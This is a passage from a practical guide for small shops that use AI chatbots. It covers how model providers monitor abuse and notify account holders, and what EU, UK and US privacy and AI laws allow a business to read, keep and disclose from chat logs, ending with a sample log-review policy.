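A vendor usually holds the account with the model provider, so conversations from all the shops it serves can reach the provider as one company's traffic. If a visitor to one shop misuses the bot, the provider may not be able to tell which shop was involved.

Providers offer a partial solution called a safety identifier, a code that stands for one end user without identifying them. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how an intermediary can pass these codes to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so that a provider can act against one user instead of everyone on the account. The codes also let OpenAI give more useful feedback about violations, according to its *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*.

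OpenAI recommends the codes but doesn't require them. Without them, it may temporarily cut off a whole organisation over suspected cybersecurity misuse on certain models. If a vendor served 300 shops from one account on such a model without using the codes, suspected misuse by a single visitor to one shop's website could temporarily disable the chatbots of all 300.

The codes work less well for shops than for services with user accounts. Most people who use a shop's chatbot haven't logged in, so the vendor can send only a code for that session. Someone the provider has blocked could get a new code by starting a new session.

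A vendor handles enough conversations to find faults too rare for any one shop to notice. If each of those 300 shops had 2,000 conversations a month and unsafe replies about self-harm were as common as in ChatGPT, the vendor's bots would give about 67 such replies a month. A vendor that checked all its traffic could find the shared cause and fix it for every shop, if its contracts allowed it to read the conversations.

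Microsoft says customers should do their own risk and safety evaluations, and AWS suggests that developers add their own ways to detect problem content, users and patterns.

Providers also sell tools for the job. Microsoft's *Foundry Safety* offers both detection of invented facts and filters that a customer can train on its own examples. Amazon's tool may be the most relevant to refund errors. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes how it uses formal logic to test a reply against a policy that the customer supplies. If the policy allows refunds only within 30 days, for example, a reply promising one on day 45 would contradict it. AWS warns that the results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy.

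These tools are optional. The shop has the policy and the vendor usually has the technical access, so neither can set them up alone.

Microsoft also gives account holders some information about misuse. *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024) announced a dashboard showing how many messages and replies the content filter had blocked, by category and severity. The dashboard could also report on users who seemed abusive if the customer supplied a code for each user. It is useful for spotting a sudden run of attacks, but its count of blocked replies doesn't show how many harmful ones the filter missed.

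### Whether the business would hear of a flag

A business usually wouldn't hear from the model provider when a classifier flags one of its chatbot's replies. Microsoft emails the account holder only after review has confirmed that the abuse passed a threshold. OpenAI describes a similar approach for GPT-5. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off access to the model.

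These notices go to the account holder. OpenAI can also send safety alerts automatically to software the account's manager has set up to receive them. If a vendor holds the account, the shop depends on the vendor to pass the message on. None of the provider rules described here requires the vendor to do that, so the shop's owner might first learn of a problem when the bot stops answering.

A shop that has its own account can miss a warning too. AWS sends its questions to the email address on the account and may suspend a customer who doesn't reply. If that address belongs to a web designer who opened the account and has since moved on, nobody at the shop will see the email. Checking the address takes a few minutes and is probably the most useful thing an owner can do about provider monitoring.

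If a vendor holds the account, the owner can ask who receives the provider's warnings and whether the vendor would report one that involved the shop. The owner can also ask whether the vendor checks conversations itself and whether it can test replies against the shop's own policies. If the vendor answers that the AI company monitors all that, the company may be checking for jailbreaks but not for wrong answers about refunds.

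### How much provider monitoring catches

None of the documents from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI or Anthropic described here gives a recall or false-positive rate for abuse monitoring. Microsoft comes closest, warning that detection may be less accurate without human review, but it doesn't say how much less.

The catch rates given earlier for OpenAI's and Microsoft's moderation services are for tools that customers run themselves. They don't measure the providers' abuse monitoring, which also looks for patterns and can involve human review. Williams and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT misbehaved, but not how many of those cases OpenAI's abuse monitoring would have caught.

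A shop can still make a rough estimate of how much the provider catches. It should assume that the provider catches none of the chatbot's wrong prices, refunds and promises. The provider's filter may block some replies that are abusive or encourage self-harm before customers see them, leaving fewer in the log. The owner still has to find the rest, and shouldn't assume there are none just because no warning email has arrived.

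## What does privacy law allow a small business to read and keep?

In the EU and the UK, a small business can usually read its own chatbot's logs to look for harmful replies without asking customers for consent. It has to tell customers that it does this, write down its reasons, and delete the logs once it no longer needs them. Health details need stronger justification, which is a problem for a health-food shop because it most needs to check health advice. In the United States, most small firms fall below the thresholds of California's privacy act, but the state's wiretap law covers firms of any size.

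### A lawful reason to read the logs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018, and the UK has had its own version since the start of 2021. Both cover information about anyone the business could identify, so they apply to a recording of a named caller and to a chat containing a name or an order number. Small firms, like large ones, need a legal ground, or "lawful basis", for keeping and reading such records.

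The usual lawful basis for log review is "legitimate interests", under Article 6(1)(f). The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, divides this basis into three tests in its guidance *Legitimate interests*, last updated on 23 March 2026.

1. Purpose. The business says what it wants to achieve and who benefits. Correcting false refund promises and dangerous advice should pass easily, since customers benefit too.
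2. Necessity. The reading has to serve that purpose, and the business must have no reasonable, less intrusive way to achieve it.
3. Balance. The customers' interests must not outweigh the shop's. The business considers what customers would expect, how sensitive the chats are, whether children use the bot, and what harm the reading could do.

Necessity matters most to how the owner reviews conversations. Waiting for complaints would be less intrusive, but it would miss the errors that customers never discover. An LLM judge would let staff read fewer chats, but it would send all 2,000 to another company, so it isn't obviously better for privacy. The plan described earlier, to read 60 of each week's 500 conversations, is easier to defend than reading everything, because the shop can explain why it picked each group. A shop with only 60 chats a week could still argue that it needs to read them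 all, since it would find almost nothing in a smaller sample.

The balance depends on the topic. A customer who asks where a parcel is probably expects staff to see the question, but one who writes about antidepressants may think that no person will read it.

The ICO advises businesses to run the three tests before they start and to keep a record, which may be short. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, has warned that legitimate interests isn't an "open door", according to Privacy Laws & Business' *New EDPB guidelines on legitimate interest open for comment* (2024). The EDPB (2026) has since published a digest of cases in which businesses relied on legitimate interests. PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest* reports that most of them failed at the balancing test.

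Since 5 February 2026 the UK has also had a legal basis called "recognised legitimate interest", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). It needs no balancing test but covers only a few purposes set by law, such as responding to emergencies and protecting children or adults at risk. An owner might use it to pass on a message from a customer in danger, but it won't cover routine checks on refund answers. Farrer & Co's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* confirms that many commercial uses still need the full assessment.

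### What customers have to know

Article 13 of the GDPR requires a business to explain how it will use personal data when it collects it, which for a chatbot means before or as the chat begins. The privacy notice must state why the business keeps chats, which lawful basis it relies on, who receives them, and how long it keeps them or how it decides that. If the basis is legitimate interests, the notice must also identify the interest. "We use your data to improve our services" is too vague to tell customers that a sales assistant may later read their conversations.

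If a shop has kept chats only to answer customers and now wants to review them, it is using them for a new purpose. The ICO says the new purpose must be compatible with the old one and recommends a fresh assessment. It's simpler to mention review in the privacy notice from the start.

A customer can object to the review, and the shop then has to stop using that customer's chats for it unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Leaving a few customers out of a random sample makes little difference to what the owner catches, so the shop has little reason to refuse. UK businesses have also needed a procedure for data protection complaints since 19 June 2026, as Farrer & Co note, and have to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days.

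### Health details

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of health data unless one of its listed exceptions applies, and legitimate interests is not among them. In October 2024, the EU Court of Justice held in Lindenapotheke (C-21/23) that the information customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online is health data, even if the medicines need no prescription. Supplements aren't medicines, so an ordinary order from a health-food shop may fall outside that ruling. But Priya, the 15-year-old in the earlier example, directly reveals a health condition when she asks about taking slimming tablets with her heart medicine.

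A pharmacy or dental practice may be able to use an exception for care by professionals with a duty of secrecy. A health-food shop will usually need explicit consent. The bot could ask for it as soon as a customer raises a health question, and offer a phone number to anyone who declines. Some customers will mention an illness before the bot has asked, and no wording can prevent that. The shop therefore has the weakest legal grounds for keeping the conversations in which a bad answer could do the most harm. It could instead stop the bot from answering any questions about medicines, which protects customers better than reviewing its answers afterwards.

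Checking whether the bot treats some groups worse raises a similar problem, because ethnicity and disability are also protected under Article 9. Since 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amends the AI Act, has let businesses use such data to find and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. The business must restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, and delete it after correcting the bias. A shop could hardly meet these conditions with an LLM judge that runs on someone else's computers. It would also need far more conversations than it has.

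A business that handles health data may also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a longer study of risks and remedies. Article 35 requires one when a use of data is likely to put people at high risk. The ICO has long treated new technology such as AI as a trigger when it is combined with another risk factor, such as sensitive data or vulnerable people. A business probably needs an assessment for a bot that discusses supplements with the public, but not for one that only tracks parcels.

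### Why coded logs are still personal data for the shop

Replacing names with codes such as "customer 17" makes logs safer to share, but the GDPR still covers them for a shop that holds the list linking codes to customers. In EDPS v SRB, decided on 4 September 2025, the EU Court of Justice considered what happens when someone else receives the coded version.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular and passed some of them to the advisory firm Deloitte. The SRB first replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to people, as datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would see their comments, and the European Data Protection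 Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed. A lower court largely sided with the SRB, and the EDPS appealed.

The court's press release, CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), sets out three findings:

- A person's opinion is information about that person, so a regulator need not examine its content or effects to establish this.
- Coded data isn't personal data for everyone in every case. If the recipient can't identify the people, it may not be personal data for that recipient.
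- The duty to inform people depends on what the organisation that collects the data can identify at the time. The SRB therefore had to mention Deloitte, whatever Deloitte could work out from the codes.

The case concerned the regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data the same way the GDPR does. UK courts may take the case into account but don't have to follow it.

Suppose the health-food shop sends coded chats to a pharmacist in another town. The chats remain personal data for the shop, which has the list of codes and the orders, but they may not be personal data for the pharmacist, as long as nothing in the text identifies the customer. The shop still has to tell customers in advance that an outside pharmacist may read their questions. The codes make very little difference if the shop sends the same chats to a weekend assistant who served half of the customers last week,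 because the assistant may recognize them from what they wrote.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted on 7 July 2026, likewise treats anonymity as something that can vary between organisations. According to LexBlog's *EDPB guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the EDPB expects AI to make it cheaper and faster to identify people from leftover details. Logs that are safe to share this year may not be safe later, which is a reason to delete shared copies too.

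In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of this recipient-by-recipient test to the GDPR. The EU's member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced it on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position would keep the present definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. None of this is law yet, and negotiations with the European Parliament come next.

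### Storage limits and the vendor's contract

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, but Article 5 says that a business may collect only the personal data its purpose requires, and may keep it in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires. A shop that reviews its logs every week can justify keeping them for some months, so that it can check earlier chats when it finds a fault or answer a late complaint. It would struggle to justify keeping every chat forever in case one proves useful. It also needs its own reason to adopt a vendor's default, such as the two years that ElevenLabs keeps transcripts and recordings.

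The vendor normally handles the chats on the shop's behalf. Article 28 then requires a contract under which the vendor acts only on the shop's instructions, keeps the data secure, gets permission before passing it to other companies, and deletes or returns it at the end. Most small firms get these terms with the product and don't negotiate them. The owner should at least check whether the contract lets the vendor use the chats to train or improve its own products. If it does, the vendor is using the chats for its own purposes and needs its own lawful basis, and customers should be told. This clause also matters a great deal in California.

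### What the EU's AI Act adds

Most of the AI Act's duties fall on the "provider", the company that supplies an AI system under its own name. For a shop's chatbot, this will usually be the vendor rather than the company that runs the underlying model.

| Duty | Who carries it | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI (Article 50(1)) | Usually the vendor | 2 August 2026 |
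| Mark AI-generated text and speech so that software can detect it (Article 50(2)) | Usually the vendor | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Tell callers if software infers emotions from their voices (Article 50(3)) | The shop | 2 August 2026 |
| Support staff in learning about AI (Article 4) | Both | 2 February 2025, in a milder form since 27 July 2026 |
| Monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months (Article 26) | The shop, for high-risk uses only | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III |

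A shop can become a provider under the EU AI Act without realizing it. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a company that builds its own chatbot and runs it under its own name. The Act's definition also covers a business that has a system developed for it, so a shop whose web designer built a custom bot on an OpenAI model may have to make the disclosure itself. Uploading a price list to a vendor's ready-made product probably doesn't make the shop a provider.

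The guidelines list helpdesk chatbots among the cases where the AI isn't obvious, so a business can't assume that customers can tell. Under the guidelines, a notice isn't sufficient if it appears only in the terms and conditions or refers vaguely to an "assistant". One prominent notice before the chat begins is enough in most cases, though reminders are likely to be necessary for health advice and complaints. A phone agent should say at the start of the call that it's an AI. The business still needs a privacy notice, because telling a customer "this is an AI" doesn't tell them that a person may read the conversation later.

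The EU AI Act's duty to keep logs for six months won't apply to a bot that answers questions about returns, but it could apply if a small firm uses one to screen job applicants. It may also apply to phone agents that give the owner a note of each caller's mood, because Annex III lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use. The Act's definition covers emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a voice, but not from words alone. The owner would have to ask the vendor which method the agent uses, or switch the feature off.

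The 2026 amendments postponed Article 26 without changing it. They also exempt high-risk systems already in use on the new date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, with separate rules for systems meant for public authorities. The relief for small firms mostly concerns paperwork for companies that build high-risk systems. A shop will notice the change to staff training. A business must now take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but it needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Spending an hour reviewing past errors with the employee who reads the logs would be a sensible measure.

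The AI Act isn't UK law, but it can apply to a UK shop whose bot serves customers in the EU.

### Wiretap claims in the United States

California's 1967 Invasion of Privacy Act lets people claim $5,000 per violation. Section 631 forbids reading a message in transit without the consent of everyone in the conversation, or helping someone else to do so. Most claims accuse the chatbot vendor of listening in as an outsider and the business of letting it. They are not about an owner reading last week's chats, which are stored messages that customers sent to the shop.

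Courts disagree about when a vendor counts as an outsider. In *Ambriz v. Google*, in February 2025, a federal court in California refused to dismiss a claim over Google's AI for customer-service calls. The court ruled that Google's alleged ability to use the calls for its own purposes was enough, whether or not it had done so. In August 2025, another judge in the same district took a similar view in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, about an AI that answers phone orders for restaurants, including a Domino's. Both rulings allowed the claims to go ahead without finding the company liable.

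The month before the ConverseNow ruling, a federal appeals court ruled for the business in *Gutierrez v. Converse*. A customer had sued over a chat window that Salesforce ran on the shoe company's website, and the court found no evidence that Salesforce had read the messages in transit. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it may help businesses that use AI chatbots less than it seems to, because an AI has to process each message to answer it.

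Recording a phone agent's calls carries an extra risk. The California Supreme Court held in *Smith v. LoanMe* (2021) that section 632.7, which covers calls involving mobile and cordless phones, applies to the business on the call as well as to eavesdroppers, so a business that records such a call without consent can be liable.

Businesses also face chatbot lawsuits outside California. A 2025 ruling in Florida allowed a class action over a health-care organisation's website chatbot, according to *10 Biggest Mistakes Businesses Make When Deploying AI Chatbots* (2026), an article by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that defends employers. The article counts five Florida cases about chatbots and tracking tools in 2021, 28 in 2024 and hundreds in 2025. The firm recommends a clear notice before the chat and suggests adding a button for customers to click to consent. It has also noticed that businesses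 featured in a vendor's testimonials tend to be sued first.

A small shop may never face such a claim, but it costs little to add a click-to-consent button and choose a vendor whose contract forbids it from using the chats for its own purposes. That contract term addresses the main issue in the Google and ConverseNow rulings.

### Privacy and health laws in the United States

The California Consumer Privacy Act has applied since January 2020, but only to businesses that meet at least one of three thresholds. Since January 2025, a business has been covered if it has annual revenue above $26.625 million; buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households; or earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. California will adjust the revenue figure again in January 2027. The invented shop, with 2,000 chats a month and no sale of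 data, would be far below all three thresholds. It would still have to keep its privacy promises, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a business of any size that misleads customers about privacy.

HIPAA, the 1996 federal health privacy law, covers health insurers, most health-care providers that bill electronically, and the companies that handle patient data for them. A dental practice that bills insurers would normally need a special contract with its chatbot vendor. HIPAA doesn't cover a health-food shop, even when a customer describes a heart condition in detail.

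Washington State's My Health My Data Act fills some of that gap. It has applied to small businesses since 30 June 2024, regardless of revenue. A business needs consent to collect more health information than it needs to provide what the customer asked for. An owner could argue that checking the bot's answers is part of providing them, but asking for consent is safer because customers can sue.

### State chatbot laws

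Most of the new state chatbot laws cover companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can meet a person's social needs through human-like conversation. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for users who talk about suicide or self-harm, but exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service. Washington's HB 2225 takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Fisher Phillips, it requires a disclosure at the start of each interaction, reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors, and a referral to professional help when users raise suicide. It also has an exemption for business uses.

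Maine's disclosure act, in force since September 2025, is more relevant to shops because it applies to trade with consumers. It requires a business to say clearly that its chatbot isn't human if a reasonable customer might think it is.

Fisher Phillips warns that a customer-service bot can lose the business exemption if people start using it for emotional support, and recommends reading conversation logs periodically to check. This seems unlikely for a bot that tracks parcels, but more plausible for a phone agent at a small clinic, which lonely patients might call every day. The firm also says that every chatbot law passed by April 2026 holds the business that deploys a bot responsible for what the bot does, whoever built it.

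### Where privacy and oversight conflict

Deleting chat logs quickly protects customers from leaks and curious staff, but some errors are discovered only after the logs would be gone. Jake Moffatt needed his screenshot of Air Canada's chatbot months after the conversation. If the only copy had been a log that the airline deleted after 30 days, he would have had much less evidence to show the tribunal.

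Deletion also limits how many people the owner can put right. Take the earlier example of a fault that affects two customers a month and reaches about 33 of them before the owner first catches it:

| Logs kept for | Customers still in the log, out of about 33 |
| --- | --- |
| 30 days | 2 |
| 90 days | 6 |
| 12 months | 24 |

Long retention helps mostly with rare faults like this one, because the owner usually catches a common fault soon enough for even a 30-day log to include everyone affected. Keeping 24,000 chats for a year would let the owner reach 18 more people than a 90-day log would. That might be justified if the bot gave them bad advice about blood thinners, but not if it quoted the wrong delivery charge. However, the chats about blood thinners also contain the most sensitive details.

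The shop can reduce the conflict by keeping old versions of the bot's instructions, price list and returns policy. These contain no personal data, so the shop can store them as long as it likes. The owner can't use them to work out whom to contact, but if a customer complains a year after a chat, they may help establish what information the bot was using at the time.

Data minimisation causes a similar problem, because a privacy tool may remove the date or age a reviewer needs to see that a reply is wrong. The law requires only that the shop use no more data than its purpose needs, so an owner checking a refund may look at the delivery date. A pharmacist checking advice about a supplement needs the customer's age and medicines but not their name. Deciding what each reviewer needs to see fits the law better than removing all personal details for everyone, and it hides fewer errors.

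Other measures serve both privacy and oversight. Separate logins protect customers and record who has read what. The written assessment makes the owner decide what to look for in the conversations, which most small firms have never written down. A simple record of conversations read, faults found and fixes made helps the owner see whether the bot is improving, and would be the first thing to show a regulator who asked whether the reading was necessary.

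### Does reading a log create a duty to act?

A shop is usually liable for its chatbot's bad reply whether or not the owner has read it, as the Air Canada ruling and the CMA's guidance show. The CMA also expects businesses to read these exchanges, so not having read the reply would be a poor defence.

Reading a conversation can start a reporting deadline. If the bot gives one customer's name and address to another, as it did in Priya's chat, that is a personal data breach. Under Article 33 of the GDPR and its UK equivalent, a business must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. An owner who spots the address in Thursday's review therefore has until Sunday to report it. The business must record the breach even if it doesn't have to report it.

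Failing to act also looks worse once a business knows about a problem. Suppose an employee flags a reply saying that a herbal remedy is safe with blood thinners, and nobody contacts the customer or corrects the bot. If a second customer is hurt, the log will help prove that the shop knew. Fisher Phillips points out that these tools leave detailed records and that chat histories can become evidence in lawsuits. A court would probably expect a business to act on a danger its own bot created, even where the law imposes no general duty to rescue strangers. A shop that promises review in its policy and then ignores the results may be in a worse legal position than one that follows a more modest policy.

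A shop whose bot falls outside the companion laws usually has no specific statutory duty to respond to messages about suicide. The owner may see such a message days late and have no way to reach the sender. It makes more sense for the bot to give a crisis line immediately and alert a person, and for the owner to use review to check that it does.

### A policy for the shop

The policy below illustrates the rules above for the invented shop, assuming it's in England, sells health foods and has 2,000 chats a month. An owner with many health enquiries should have a lawyer check the policy.

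- Notice. Before the first message, the chat window says: "You're talking to an AI, which can make mistakes. We keep chats for 90 days, and our staff read some of them to check its answers." A link leads to the full privacy notice, which names the vendor and mentions the outside pharmacist. If a customer raises a health question, the bot asks for explicit consent to store and review the answer, and offers a phone number instead.
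- Access. The owner and one named employee can read logs, each with their own login. The pharmacist receives only the question, the reply, and the customer's age and medicines. The vendor may not train on the chats.
- Sample. The shop reads 60 conversations a week, chosen as in the earlier two-hour plan, and leaves out anyone who objects.
- Retention. The vendor's dashboard deletes chats after 90 days. The owner moves a conversation to a locked folder if it contains a harmful reply or might lead to a claim, and checks the folder every year. Six years is the usual limit for contract claims in England. The record of faults and fixes contains no names, so the shop can keep it indefinitely.
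- Escalation. Whoever finds a problem follows the table.

| What the reader finds | What happens next |
| --- | --- |
| Someone who may be in immediate danger | Ring the emergency services if the log identifies the person, and tell the owner at once |
| Dangerous health advice | Stop the bot answering on that topic and contact the customer the same day |
| One customer's details given to another | Record it, and decide within 72 hours whether to report it to the ICO |
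| A wrong price, refund or promise | Put it right with the customer and correct the document within a week |
| A complaint or legal threat about a chat | Stop that chat from being deleted, and acknowledge any data protection complaint within 30 days |

A shop in California could use most of the same policy, but it would have customers click a button to agree to recording before the chat starts. Before asking how it can help, its phone agent would tell callers that they are speaking to an AI and that the call is being recorded.
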